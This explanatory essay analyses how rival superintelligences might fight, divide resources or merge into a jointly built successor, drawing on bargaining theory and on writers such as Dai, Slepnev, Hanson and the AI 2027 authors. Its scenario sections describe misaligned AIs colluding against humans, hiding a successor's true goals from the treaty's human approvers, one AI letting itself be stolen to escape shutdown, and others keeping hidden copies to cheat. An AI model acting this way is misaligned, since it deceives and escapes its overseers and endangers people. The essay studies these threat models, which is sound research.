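# Bargaining and value merger between superintelligences with different goals

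## What rival superintelligences would bargain over

A superintelligence is an AI far better than the best humans at every cognitive task. If two existed with different goals, both would want to use the same matter and energy. They might fight over it, divide it and pursue their goals separately, or build one new AI that serves both sets of goals and hand everything over to it. People who discuss the question online call this kind of merger a "value handshake".

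Since the mid-twentieth century, economists and political scientists have studied how parties with opposed interests bargain, and why they sometimes go to war instead. Since at least 2008, writers on advanced AI have applied that theory to superintelligences and added options that no king or company has had, such as rewriting one's own goals as part of a treaty. Nobody has observed two superintelligences negotiating, so most of what follows is argument and mathematics.

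### Preferences as numbers

To describe precisely what an AI wants, theorists use a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. An agent often can't be sure what an action will lead to, so it can multiply the number for each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome and add up the results. The total is the action's expected utility, and expected utility theory recommends the action with the highest total.

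The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates expected utility with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry but carrying an umbrella has utility 5, getting wet has 0, and staying dry with free hands has 10. Taking the umbrella yields 5 in any weather, while leaving it at home yields an expected 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities were instead 4, 2 and 8, the order of preference would be the same, but leaving the umbrella would yield 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4 against 4 for taking it, so the walker should leave it. The gaps between utilities therefore matter as well as their order, because the gaps determine which gambles the agent would accept.

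Utility here describes which outcomes an agent would choose over others, not how much pleasure they bring. An AI can want paperclips without enjoying them or feeling anything at all. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) lists a few assumptions that together guarantee that an agent has a utility function. For instance, the agent can compare any two prospects, and if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.

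The scale of utility is arbitrary, like that of temperature. Doubling all of an agent's utilities, or adding seven to each, doesn't change its choices. So a utility of 10 for one agent and 5 for another doesn't show that the first gains more, and a theory of bargaining has to work without such comparisons. It also has to assume that the bargainers fit expected utility theory, the prevailing account of how to choose means to one's ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes four challenges to that account, including risk aversion and goods that may not be comparable.

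### Paperclips and staples

Suppose AI P wants as many paperclips as possible and AI S wants as many staples as possible. Together they can reach a fixed stock of resources that is equally good for making either. Each AI values its share linearly, so one more percent of the stock is worth the same to it however much it already has. It therefore doesn't care whether it gets half the stock for certain or a fair coin toss for all or nothing. If getting the whole stock has utility 1 and getting nothing has utility 0, each AI's utility equals its share.

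P is the stronger of the two. If they fight, it wins with probability 0.6 and takes everything that survives, but the war destroys 20% of the stock. These odds come from Slate Star Codex's *The Hour I First Believed*, a 2018 essay in which the blogger Scott Alexander imagines a paperclip-making AI from Earth meeting a thumbtack-making AI from the Andromeda galaxy. War is then worth

- 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 to P, and
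- 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 to S.

This pair of numbers is the disagreement point, which is what each party expects to get without a deal. Nash measured all gains from that point, which he described as the expectation of "no cooperation between the bargainers". In the simple case he studied, neither party can help or harm the other without the other's consent, so failing to agree leaves both as they were. But for P and S the alternative to a deal is an attack, so what S can expect without a deal depends on how well it fights.

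P will accept any peaceful split that gives it more than 0.48. S will accept any split that leaves it more than 0.32, which means P gets less than 0.68. Any split that gives P between 0.48 and 0.68 is therefore better than war for both of them, and these splits make up the bargaining range.

| Outcome | Worth to P | Worth to S | Who prefers it to war |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | 0.48 | 0.32 | – |
| P gets 45% | 0.45 | 0.55 | S only |
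| P gets 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | Both |
| P gets 60% | 0.60 | 0.40 | Both |
| P gets 66% | 0.66 | 0.34 | Both |
| P gets 70% | 0.70 | 0.30 | P only |

The range is 0.20 wide, which is the fraction that war would destroy, and the two are always equal. If P wins with probability *p* and war destroys a fraction *d*, war is worth *p*(1 − *d*) to P and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to S. These sum to 1 − *d*, so peace leaves an extra *d* for the two to share. Changing *p* moves the range without changing its width. If P's chance of victory rises to 0.9, for example, the range runs from 0.72 to 0.92. If the chance stays at 0.6 but war destroys only 1%, the range narrows to between 0.594 and 0.604.

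Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it leaves at least one party better off and nobody worse off. In Nash's example, Bill owns a book worth 2 to him and 4 to Jack, and Jack owns a pen worth 1 to him and 10 to Bill. If they swap, Bill gains 8 and Jack gains 3. Replacing the war between P and S with a 60–40 split is also a Pareto improvement, since P goes from 0.48 to 0.60 and S from 0.32 to 0.40. But no peaceful split is a Pareto improvement over another, because a move from 60–40 to 62–38, for example, takes from S exactly what it gives to P. The two AIs therefore agree that they shouldn't fight but still disagree about how to split, and theorists have proposed several rival rules for picking a single deal from the range.

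### Why would they ever fight?

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, applied this arithmetic to nations. In his version the winner gets everything it wanted, and each state loses something by fighting, *c*A for one and *c*B for the other. Both then prefer any deal between *p* − *c*A and *p* + *c*B to war. Losing a fifth of the stock at odds of 60–40 is an expected loss of 0.12 for P and 0.08 for S, so the formula gives 0.48 and 0.68 again. In Fearon's dollar example, two people can split $100, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum at even odds. The fight is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each, so any split from $31–$69 to $69–$31 leaves both better off.

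P and S both know beforehand that a war would destroy resources, and both expect to do worse by fighting than by accepting any of a range of available deals. If a better deal always exists, why would intelligent agents ever fight?

P's expected gain of 0.48 from attacking is better than nothing, but it doesn't explain why P would attack when it could have 0.60 instead. Fearon made the same complaint about much of the earlier scholarship on war, which explained why fighting might look worthwhile but not what kept leaders from finding a bargain that both sides preferred. He thought the usual appeal to anarchy fell short in the same way. Without a world government, nothing stops states from using force, but that doesn't explain why they would choose an option that leaves them both worse off.

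Some common explanations of human wars apply poorly to superintelligences. Human leaders can be biased or rash, and they can order wars in which soldiers and citizens suffer the losses. A superintelligence should be less prone to bias and rashness, and P itself would lose paperclips if it chose war. Fearon was most interested in the remaining wars, those between parties who reason well and weigh the losses. He attributed them mainly to private information that each side has reason to misrepresent and to promises that a side would later have reason to break.

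His result needs three conditions, which the example meets by design: there is a true probability that one side would win, the parties can divide the stakes as finely as they like, and neither party prefers a gamble to a guaranteed share equal to its average payoff. Risk aversion widens the range of splits that both sides would accept. Suppose each AI's utility were the square root of its share, so that each additional percent mattered less than the one before. P would then value the war no more than a guaranteed 29% of the stock, and S no more than a guaranteed 13%, so both would accept any split that gave P between 29% and 87%.

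A taste for risk is a bigger obstacle to a fixed split. If each side's utility were the square of its share, P would hold out for 62% and S for 51%, so no fixed split would satisfy both. They could still draw lots for the whole stock, with a 60% chance for P and 40% for S. Each would have the same chance of winning as in the war, and nothing would be destroyed, provided the loser accepted the result. Fearon mentions Mafia dons who, to avoid a war, apparently used a lottery to allocate construction contracts among their families.

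### What the question takes for granted

Bargaining requires at least two superintelligences. In a December 2025 talk, *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, Millidge sorted visions of the future into "AI monotheism" and "AI polytheism". (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI with broadly human abilities.) In the monotheist vision, one AI improves itself until it is vastly more intelligent than anything else, so it has no equal to bargain with. In the polytheist vision, many AIs compete.

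Forecasters have recently given more attention to futures with several powerful AIs. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote an earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, in which a single company dominated the American race. By the start of 2026 the group saw a few companies competing for the lead, and its *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives the leading company two rivals only a month behind. Later in the story, a stolen American AI and its Chinese counterpart join forces in something like a "corporate merger". Such a scenario can make it plausible that several powerful AIs will exist at once, but it's weak evidence about what they would do next.

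The AIs must also be matched closely enough that neither can defeat the other without losses. Even an AI that is certain to lose can bargain if the war would be destructive. If P were certain to win but the war destroyed 20% of the stock, war would be worth 0.80 to P and nothing to S, so P would do better to give S any share less than 20% than to fight. If P were certain to win without losses, S would have nothing to offer, and P would take everything.

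The goals must also draw on the same resources. An AI that wanted only a thousand paperclips would soon finish and could leave the rest of the universe to a rival that wanted staples. P has no such limit, so any metal used for staples is metal it can't use for paperclips. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, which applies Fearon's model to conflict between people and AI of broadly human ability, starts from much the same situation, in which two powerful parties with different values want the same scarce resources, and anything they put into fighting is unavailable for their other goals.

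None of this requires either AI to hate the other, and the two products stand for whatever the AIs value. The arithmetic is the same if S is an aligned AI, which pursues what the humans it answers to would want on reflection, and P is a misaligned AI, which pursues something else. "Staples" would then stand for everything those humans care about.

### War, partition and merger

War takes the parties to the disagreement point. Alexander's essay gives several reasons to fear war besides the risk of losing. The winner could be left so weak that a third party destroys it. The loser might destroy what it couldn't keep, and nobody knows how much damage a superintelligence could do; Alexander's extreme case is a vacuum collapse that destroys the universe. The 20% in the example has to cover all such losses.

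In a partition, the AIs divide the resources and each keeps its own goals. In a 60–40 split, P turns its share into paperclips and S turns its share into staples.

In a merger, the parties build a single new AI that serves a combination of their goals, and they give it their resources. In *trade or merge?*, a short message to a mailing list, Dai (2008) described two AIs creating a third that tries to optimize a weighted average of their utility functions, then transferring all their information and physical assets to it. In Alexander's version, both AIs replace their own programming with that of an agreed "child superintelligence", which makes the two products in a 60–40 mix.

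On the base numbers, a 60–40 partition and a successor that makes a 60–40 mix would fill the universe with the same objects in the same amounts, so P gets 0.60 and S gets 0.40 either way. P or S would have reason to prefer one arrangement only because of something the example leaves out, such as regions better suited to one product or doubt about what the successor would do.

Dai suggested that AIs would find merging more efficient than trading, and that any society of them might voluntarily become one. The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Prefer Law to Values*, on Overcoming Bias, that humans and robots need shared law to keep the peace but can do without shared values. Applied to two AIs, that reasoning favors partition. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) take the danger of war between advanced AIs seriously enough to ask, in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*,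 when technical work could make it less likely.

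## The case for merging into one successor

The argument for merging starts from a comparison with business that Dai made in 2008. Two companies that want to cooperate can trade or merge. If they trade, they have to haggle and enforce their contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these problems but increases agency costs, the losses that arise because the people who do a company's work don't fully share its owners' aims.

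Two AIs that trade have to keep policing each other, as two companies do. Dai argued that they could avoid these ongoing agency costs by merging. Their successor would want only the agreed combination of their goals, so they would only have to check it once, while building it.

Suppose, for example, that P and S have settled on a 60–40 split. If they stay separate and each uses 5% of its share to guard its border and inspect the other, P ends up with 0.57 of the stock and S with 0.38. If they merge and use 1% of the stock to build and check the successor, P gets 0.594 and S gets 0.396. But if the checking used up 10% of the stock, both would do better to stay separate. So Dai's conclusion depends on the check using little of the stock.

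Dai thought it would be easier for two AIs to check a new AI they build together than to check one that already exists. An existing AI can send another a copy of its source code, but the recipient can't easily tell whether the sender is really running that code. A new AI has no history to check, and both of its builders can watch the whole construction. Dai said only that this "seems much easier", and he didn't discuss whether one builder could slip in a flaw that the other would miss.

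He also considered minds that can't merge but can rewrite themselves. A group of them could adopt one common goal, with a trusted outsider checking that each member had done so. Such groups might keep combining until only two were left, with no outsider to check them. P and S are in that position from the start, so they'd have to rely on a successor that both can inspect.

Dai returned to the idea in a 2019 forum post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*. AIs that can merge don't need law to keep the peace among themselves, so he thought that working toward the shared law Hanson favored would probably be futile. He also considered corrigible AIs, which let humans shut them down or change how they function. Such an AI seemingly couldn't merge with one that doesn't accept human control, or that accepts it on different terms. If merging is a large competitive advantage,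 corrigible AIs would lack it.

### What a merged AI could do better

War would bring losses, and Alexander suggested on Slate Star Codex that it might also be unnecessary, because two superintelligences might both be able to predict who would win, and how, before any fighting began. They would then learn nothing new by fighting, and could go straight to a settlement in proportion to the odds.

He thought merging would be more attractive than dividing the universe, partly because some resources might suit one product better than the other. Suppose half the stock is ore that yields 1.5 times the average number of paperclips but only half the average number of staples, and the other half is the reverse. If P and S divide each kind of ore 60–40, P gets 0.60 and S gets 0.40, as before. A successor could instead make paperclips from all of the first kind and a fifth of the second, and staples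 from the rest. P would then get 0.80 and S would get 0.60.

P and S could reach the same result by partition if they knew at the start which ore was which. P would take all of its better ore and a fifth of the other. If they don't know, the successor has an advantage because it can reassign each deposit on finding it, while two separate AIs would have to negotiate a new trade every time.

The other advantage Alexander describes is defensive. If a third party threatened two allied AIs, each might hope that the other would do the fighting, whereas a merged AI would act as one.

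His argument requires the AIs to know the odds of the war and agree on them, and he proposed the merger only for superintelligences "that trusted each other".

### Agreeing on how the war would end

Vladimir Slepnev had argued a year earlier that sufficiently rational agents would agree on the odds. His forum post *Self-modification as a game theory problem* (2017) compares cooperating with a rival to rewriting oneself. In both cases, an AI needs to know that the actions of another agent, either the rival or its own new version, will serve its goals. This is hard because an agent can't fully understand another agent as powerful and complex as itself. If the parallel holds, an AI that has safely rewritten itself already has some of the tools it would need to build a successor with a rival.

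In the comments on the post, one reader predicted that sufficiently advanced agents would go to war, since either could fake the source code it showed the other. Slepnev disagreed, arguing that war wastes resources, so two agents fight only when they expect different results, and then at least one of them is wrong. He thought sufficiently rational agents would agree on the likely result and share the resources in that proportion.

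P and S would have to disagree by quite a lot about who would win before they fought. Suppose war would destroy 20% of the stock, P believes it would win with probability 0.8, and S believes it would win with probability 0.6. War then looks worth 0.64 of the stock to P and 0.48 to S. Those add up to 1.12, so no split of the stock can satisfy both. Correct estimates of their chances would add up to 1, and at this level of destruction they have room for a deal unless their estimates add up to 1.25 or more.

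Slepnev suggested that if the AIs couldn't agree on their odds of winning by talking, they could bind themselves to the result of a simulated war, or of a real war over 1% of the universe. If war destroys 20% of the resources being fought over, the small war would destroy 0.2% of the universe's resources instead of 20%.

Two agents can share all their evidence and still disagree if they began with different assumptions. Slepnev proposed treating the difference in belief as a difference in what they care about. An AI that gives a coin a 90% chance of landing heads will place the same bets as one that thinks the coin is fair but cares nine times as much about what happens if it lands heads. P and S could therefore adopt one set of probabilities, adjust their utility functions to fit, and bargain only over goals. But the adjustment doesn't change what either AI would choose, so an overconfident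 P would still turn down the 60–40 split, and S would have to offer a deal that gave P more if P turned out to be strong.

Another commenter raised Fearon's two main causes of war. An AI might exaggerate its strength or keep a weapon secret, and greater intelligence doesn't obviously make an AI's promises more reliable. Slepnev replied that by "sufficiently rational" he meant something close to a mathematical ideal, including the ability to bind oneself in advance. That definition protects his conclusion by narrowing it to ideal agents. He showed why they would avoid war, but a real superintelligence could be far cleverer than any human and still fall short of the ideal. He also conceded that almost nothing was known about how AIs would bargain.

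### Slepnev's four steps

Slepnev then described a merger in which neither AI has to prove that it is rational:

1. The AIs bargain over the design of a joint successor. They can use any means of communication.
2. They build the successor in a place that both of them monitor.
3. They gradually transfer all their resources to it.
4. Both original AIs shut down, and the successor pursues their combined goals.

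The order matters because neither P nor S hands over anything it could have used in a war until the third step, and then only a little at a time. If the talks fail, they're back at the disagreement point and neither has given anything up. During construction, each can inspect the work and walk away if it finds something wrong.

Slepnev said the AIs could design the process so that any departure from it would help the other side. He didn't explain how, and the most detailed answer came eight years later in a piece of fiction.

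### Consensus-1

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues (2025) imagine an American AI called Agent-5 and a Chinese AI called DeepCent-2. Both AIs are misaligned, in somewhat different ways, so they aren't natural allies. But neither wants to fight the other, and they agree to support each other's interests against the humans.

By 2029 both countries have built up huge arsenals. The AIs propose a treaty to replace themselves with a single successor, Consensus-1, and design it and its hardware together. Under international monitoring, the United States replaces all the chips that run Agent-5, and China does the same with the chips that run its own AI. Consensus-1's goals are a compromise between those of the two AIs. The humans who approved the treaty don't know this, and its stated purpose is to help both nations and everyone else flourish.

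Kokotajlo and colleagues separately discuss whether such a deal could work, dividing it into two steps, designing the successor and letting it take over. In 2025 they called the design "impossible today" because a developer could write down the goals an AI should have but couldn't check whether training had instilled them. They expected it to become easy once researchers learned how to align a superintelligence, arguing that a developer who can make one follow a written specification can also make one follow a treaty.

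Handing over to the successor may still be tricky, because each side has to make sure that the other is really replacing its old AI. The main argument that this can work is that cheating gets less attractive as the replacement proceeds. Suppose one party breaks the deal when 30% of its infrastructure already runs the successor. It would then have to fight that 30% as well as everything its rival has.

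The same reasoning applies to P and S. Suppose P has 60 units of hardware and S has 40, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the hardware that fights. War still destroys 20% of the stock. The deal is a 60–40 mix, and the successor sides with whichever party keeps to it.

| Share of both sides' hardware replaced | If P defects: P's units against the rest | Worth to P | If S defects: S's units against the rest | Worth to S |
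|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 v. 40 | 0.48 | 40 v. 60 | 0.32 |
| 10% | 54 v. 46 | 0.43 | 36 v. 64 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 42 v. 58 | 0.34 | 28 v. 72 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 30 v. 70 | 0.24 | 20 v. 80 | 0.16 |
| 90% | 6 v. 94 | 0.05 | 4 v. 96 | 0.03 |

Keeping the deal is worth 0.60 to P and 0.40 to S. The temptation to defect only shrinks over time. Even at the beginning, when defecting amounts to starting the original war, both do better by keeping the deal.

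Delay also gains neither side anything. Suppose P has replaced 30% of its hardware and S has replaced none. If S attacks now, it faces P's remaining 42 units and the successor's 18, a total of 60, so its chance of winning is still 40%. The two sides therefore don't have to replace their hardware at exactly the same rate, which is perhaps the best feature of the scheme. But the successor must treat S's refusal to continue as a breach, or S could stop halfway and demand better terms from a weakened P.

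All these figures depend on strength being proportional to hardware. If P kept control of one weapon that could wreck everything, it could replace 99% of its chips and still be dangerous. P and S would therefore have to agree on what to hand over first, as well as how fast.

### Cheating at the shutdown

One of Slepnev's critics thought the fourth step was the weak one. If both AIs are supposed to shut down at the same moment, each can gain by staying on while the other shuts down. He added that in his experience of business, almost every deal involved some cheating, in a new form each time. Slepnev answered that an AI could devise a very secure merging process and that humans didn't need to work it out. This answer is weak, because the AI looking for a way to cheat would be just as clever.

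The gradual handover is better because the originals have almost no hardware left to fight with by the time they shut down. If P has transferred 99% of its hardware and then refuses to switch off, it has 0.6 units against 99.4.

An AI can also hide from punishment. In the discussion of Dai's 2019 post, one reader doubted that AIs would coordinate more easily than humans, because others can find and punish a person, while a program can copy itself anywhere and go back on its word. Kokotajlo and colleagues accept that both sides could easily keep secret data centers running the old AI. But once the successor runs most of a country's infrastructure, the treaty obliges it to find and expose them, which would make secret cheating very risky too. This argument is persuasive for large data centers, which need a lot of power and equipment, but less so for a stored copy that could be started at a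 better moment.

They conclude that the process removes the need for trust or goodwill. This can be reconciled with Alexander's earlier condition that the AIs trust each other. P doesn't have to trust S's promises, but it does have to trust the successor, because the successor punishes cheating. If S has secretly rigged the successor, every chip that P hands over makes S stronger.

Gatlen's main criticism in *AI 2027 Response* concerned this point. He agreed that the two AIs had a motive to make a deal, and guessed there was about a 70% chance that the weaker one could do enough harm to make a deal worthwhile if negotiating used no resources. But he doubted that the weaker AI could tell whether the stronger one was deceiving it about the successor. He compared the weaker AI to a used-car buyer who can't tell good cars from bad and so won't pay full price for any. It would demand extra to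 make up for its doubts, perhaps more than the stronger AI would give.

Under the base numbers, merging can still be worthwhile despite some such doubts, so checks on the successor need to be fairly good but not perfect. Suppose S thinks there is a 25% chance that P has rigged the successor to make nothing but paperclips. S would then need a promised share of about 43% for the merger to match the 0.32 it expects from war, and P would be willing to promise up to 52%. Once S's doubt passes about 38%, no share satisfies both.

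Gatlen suggested that the two AIs might prefer a lottery. In his example, a fight has a 50% chance of destroying both, a 40% chance of leaving Agent-5 in control, and a 10% chance of leaving the Chinese AI in control. They could instead agree to delete one of them at random, with an 80% chance that Agent-5 survives and a 20% chance that the Chinese AI does. This would double each AI's chance of survival without requiring them to combine their goals. But the loser would have to let itself be deleted, and Gatlen admitted that he didn't know how the two could guarantee that without a stronger third party. The simultaneous shutdown has the same problem, but the lottery has no gradual handover to ease it.

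The handover also takes time. In the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, the AIs need nearly a year to make enough chips that can run only the successor. For the first few months, governments keep about 90% of the world's AI computing power shut down, and the treaty could collapse at any moment. Gatlen had warned that a long process gives human overseers more time to become suspicious and other developers more time to build something more capable than either party.

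### Can an AI's values be separated from the rest of it?

P and S have goals that fit in a sentence, but a real superintelligence's goals might not. If it is a neural network, those goals may be spread through billions of numbers that also store its knowledge and reasoning. One reader of Dai's 2019 post pointed out that even an AI that acted as though it had a utility function might hold it in a form that was very hard to write down. Another argued that if AIs have no explicit utility functions, saying that AIs could merge their utility functions is hardly better than saying that humans could.

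Dai replied that the AIs wouldn't need to write anything down, because they could find the parts of their networks that score outcomes, copy them, and build a successor that pursued a weighted average of the two scores. They would probably still need some understanding of how those parts worked to agree on the weights. Whether any such average can represent both parties fairly is a separate mathematical question.

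Some AIs may have values too entangled with everything else to isolate, but Dai saw no reason why AIs with separable values shouldn't be nearly as intelligent. Those AIs could merge, coordinate better and outcompete the rest. He also expected a self-improving AI to end up with a stable, explicit statement of its values, because this would protect it from manipulation and from gradual changes in its goals.

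Competition of that kind needs many AIs and enough time for some to displace others. If only two superintelligences exist and both have entangled values, competition hasn't yet weeded them out, and they would have to bargain as they are. Gatlen expected this to be slow. He estimated a roughly 90% chance that Agent-5 would need more than a year to extract its own values and transplant them with better than 99% accuracy, though he acknowledged that the figure was a guess. A delay that long could be enough to make two nervous rivals fight instead.

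Dai answered that AIs could negotiate and build a successor with compromise values even without explicit utility functions. The closest human equivalent he could think of was having and raising children together, but he expected merging to be much easier and more effective for AIs, and to take far fewer resources. He thought AIs with simple values, such as a paperclip maker, would have an advantage in making their values explicit and in merging, which he considered bad news for humans. An AI that cared about everything humans care about would have far more values to extract, check and bargain over than a paperclip maker would, so it might be left out of mergers that simpler AIs could complete.

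The parties could avoid much of the work of extracting their values by giving the successor a treaty to enforce instead of a blend of those values. Kokotajlo and colleagues mention this as an alternative, and the AI Futures Project adopted it in a newer scenario in 2026, in which Consensus-1 polices an agreed division of space among three AIs that each keep their own goals. The AIs have to settle who gets what, but they don't have to find out exactly what any of them values. Even so, when the successor is running on most of the world's AI chips, its designers are only "fairly certain" that they built the agreement into its goals.

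## The case for dividing resources and staying separate

People with very different values live under the same laws and trade with one another but seldom try to combine their goals. Superintelligences might do the same. P and S would agree on who owns what, each would make its own product from its own share, and they would trade whenever both gained.

Hanson makes this argument about humans and robots in an essay on Overcoming Bias. He asks readers to imagine that they have to leave their country and choose another. Most would look for a place where their skills were in demand, good products were cheap, and theft and violence were kept in check. Few would compare how the inhabitants answer surveys about values. Retirees would worry less about demand for their skills but would still need protection from theft. Hanson thinks humans will be in the retirees' position once robots are vastly more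 capable. Humans will have little to sell, but if the robots respect their property, even a modest income should buy a comfortable life in a very rich universe.

He adds the condition that the robots keep the peace among themselves with the same law they apply to humans. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive explains why this might protect people who can no longer defend themselves or do useful work. Property is secure because everyone expects everyone else to respect it. If AIs seized what humans own, they would weaken that expectation and put their own property at risk.

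In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, also on Overcoming Bias, Hanson responds to the philosopher David Chalmers's warning that a powerful AI with the wrong values would bring disaster. Hanson argues that people keep the peace with distant foreigners mainly by making commitments and monitoring important actions, which takes little empathy or similarity. Different tastes can even help, since someone who wants a house with a sea view won't bid against a richer neighbor who prefers mountains. P and S don't have this advantage, because paperclips and staples take the same metal, and they would have less to fight about if staples had to be made of copper.

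Hanson's argument is also weaker for two AIs than for a large society of them. Someone who robs a neighbor has to worry about the police and everyone else who owns property. If P robs S, there is no one else to punish P or to lose confidence in the law. Any law between the two is a treaty that each has to enforce with its own weapons.

### Would AIs that can merge need law?

Dai's 2019 post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, disputes Hanson's condition, arguing that AIs that could merge wouldn't need law among themselves. A merged AI could then take human property without endangering its own. Dai also thought that a comfortable retirement would be a poor result even if it lasted, because most of the universe's potential would still be wasted.

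If AIs can merge, this is a strong objection to relying on law to protect humans. It doesn't show that two AIs would prefer merging to a secure border.

Matthew Barnett, of the AI start-up Mechanize, doubts that AIs will be able to merge so early. He expects their ability to coordinate to improve gradually, so people could see power concentrating and respond. He thinks AIs will be only modestly better than humans at coordinating when humans hand over control, and that smarter descendants can deal with any later problem. Engineers can average the numbers inside two neural networks, but Barnett doubts that this reliably produces an agent that pursues both networks' goals. He also points out that copies of one AI might not act as a unit, since each copy could care about what happens to itself.

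Barnett expects AIs with different goals to work within a system of compromise, trade and law. An AI that wants paperclips could take a job and spend its wages on them. Seizing power would be risky, since the plan could fail or be discovered early, and every ally would make a leak more likely. AIs would also have a selfish reason to protect the property of the old and weak, because newer models will eventually make them obsolete too.

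Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose a legal route to such a system in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They would let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for harm. Humans and AIs could then make many low-stakes deals, and either side would lose the profits of future trade if it turned violent. They accept that catastrophic conflict could still arise in many ways.

Critics of Barnett replied that an AI might lose very little in a war on Earth compared with what it could win. If an AI expects to fill the galaxy with factories, a delay of fifty years may hardly matter to it. Barnett had argued that an AI would have little reason to attack humans because they would be weak, but that weakness would also leave them little to bargain with. If an AI were certain to win and the war would destroy 1% of the resources, it would never give humans more than 1% to avoid fighting. Another critic asked how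 anyone could know that a safe way to stop AIs from uniting would still exist after humans had handed over control. Barnett answered that smarter agents with more information would probably handle the problem better, though this depends on their wanting to solve it.

### How rivalry could protect humans

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, examines what humans would gain if several superintelligences stayed separate. Each AI in his model can take whatever it likes from the humans in its own area but can't take anything from its equally strong rivals. It wants the humans' zinc to make paperclips. In every period, the AI can buy zinc, steal all of it, or "skim" a smaller amount. If it ever steals everything, the humans permanently move part of their production to a rival's area.

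Suppose stealing everything is worth 10 to the AI, skimming is worth 6 in each period, and what remains after the humans leave is worth 2 in each period. The AI's patience is a number δ between 0 and 1, the value it puts today on one unit that it will receive next period. Skimming forever is worth 6/(1 − δ), and stealing at once is worth 10 + 2δ/(1 − δ). The AI therefore skims if δ is at least 0.5. At 0.9, for example, skimming is worth 60 and stealing only 28. Thompson's general condition is

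δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*,

where *S* is the payoff from stealing everything, *T* the payoff from skimming and *s* the payoff in each period after the humans leave.

In this version of the model, the AI never pays for zinc, because skimming is always cheaper. Competition limits theft but doesn't end it, and this protection disappears if the AIs collude or one of them becomes dominant. A merger would also remove it, since humans would have nowhere to flee. Thompson expects a patient monopolist to tax humans lightly enough that they keep producing, though humans would be worse off than under competing AIs.

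Insecure borders would also harm humans. If many AIs have a weak claim to the same zinc, each may get only one chance to grab it and has no reason to hold back. Thompson suggests that humans could then produce only enough to live on until an AI paid them in advance.

The model assumes that the AIs already have stable territories, so it can't show that a partition would last. Its result also depends on humans remaining useful. Thompson argues that even an AI that was better at everything might leave humans to make zinc while it used its own computing power for harder work. But if the AI could earn 7 per period by using the humans' land and equipment itself, it would steal them no matter how patient it was, because it would get 10 in the first period and 7 in every later one, instead of 6 in every period. *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a response to Hanson, starts from the same worry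 that, at first glance, a powerful AI would take a human's property whenever it was worth more, minus the cost of stealing it, than anything the human would produce with it.

### Partition and merger compared

P has to watch S's factories, ships and weapons to divide resources safely, but it doesn't have to understand S's goals. If they merge instead, P has to be sure of the successor's goals, which may be much harder to inspect than a factory. However, the successor needs only one thorough check, while P and S would have to watch each other for as long as both existed if they stayed separate.

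This difference matters over a long future. Suppose a merger has a 5% chance of producing a successor that betrays one side, while a partition has a 0.1% chance of breaking down in any year. The partition is safer for about the first 51 years, but after a thousand years the chance that it has broken down is 63%. A lasting partition would therefore have to become safer over time, perhaps because defense became easier than attack. Partition does have the advantage that P and S would still have their own forces after a breach and could repair the agreement, whereas neither original AI would remain to correct a faulty merger.

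Trade could recover much of what a merger gains from joint production. In the earlier example with two kinds of ore, dividing each kind 60–40 gave P 0.60 and S 0.40, compared with 0.80 and 0.60 under a successor. Suppose P then traded staple ore equal to a fifth of the whole stock for the same amount of S's paperclip ore. Even if haggling and transport wasted a tenth of the ore traded, P would end up with 0.77 and S with 0.57.

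Border defense is harder to cut back. If P and S each use 5% of their share for defense, both could reduce this to 2.5% without either becoming weaker relative to the other. But each would do better if it secretly kept its forces while the other disarmed. A merged AI would avoid this problem because it would have no internal border to guard.

So far, each AI has cared only about how much of its own product exists, but some goals concern what happens everywhere. Hanson acknowledged that people can have "meddling preferences" about how others live, but he expected peace and productivity to matter more to them. An AI might not have the same priorities. Suppose P dislikes staples and S dislikes paperclips, while the odds of victory and the losses from war stay the same as before.

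| How much each AI dislikes the other's product | War is worth to P | War is worth to S | P's share in deals that both prefer to war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.48 | 0.32 | 48% to 68% |
| Half as much as it likes its own | 0.32 | 0.08 | 54.7% to 61.3% |
| As much as it likes its own | 0.16 | −0.16 | None |

The range shrinks as the dislike grows, because war destroys resources that would partly have gone into something each AI hates. In the last row, the two AIs want exactly opposite things. A 58–42 split is worth the same as war to both, and any other split is worse than war for one of them. Merging wouldn't help, since the successor would still make both products.

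A merger could help with a narrower objection. Suppose S wants no factory anywhere to use workers that can suffer, and P would lose 1% of its output by avoiding them. P might agree in return for a little more metal. Under a partition, S would have to inspect every factory in P's territory forever, whereas a merged successor could follow the rule itself.

### Three AIs divide space

The AI Futures Project's January 2026 scenario combines a partition with a jointly built enforcer. An American company's AI, Agent-4, has goals that conflict with its developers'. Fearing a shutdown, it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy. The leading Chinese AI, which is also misaligned, joins forces with Agent-4 and becomes far more capable, and its company renames it Deep-2. Elara-3, an aligned AI that works for the United States, opposes them.

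By December 2027, Agent-4 and Deep-2 control many of the weapons of several countries and have helped terrorist groups begin making dangerous viruses. In November they had estimated their chance of taking over the world at only 10%. Elara-3 is backed by more computing power and will soon surpass them, so they offer a deal while they can still make a serious threat. They care little for Earth and let Elara-3 keep it. Deep-2 gets 50% of the rest of the universe, Agent-4 gets 25%, and Elara-3 gets 25% to use on behalf of the United States and its allies. Deep-2 gets twice Agent-4's share because it has more computing power and the trust of the Chinese government.

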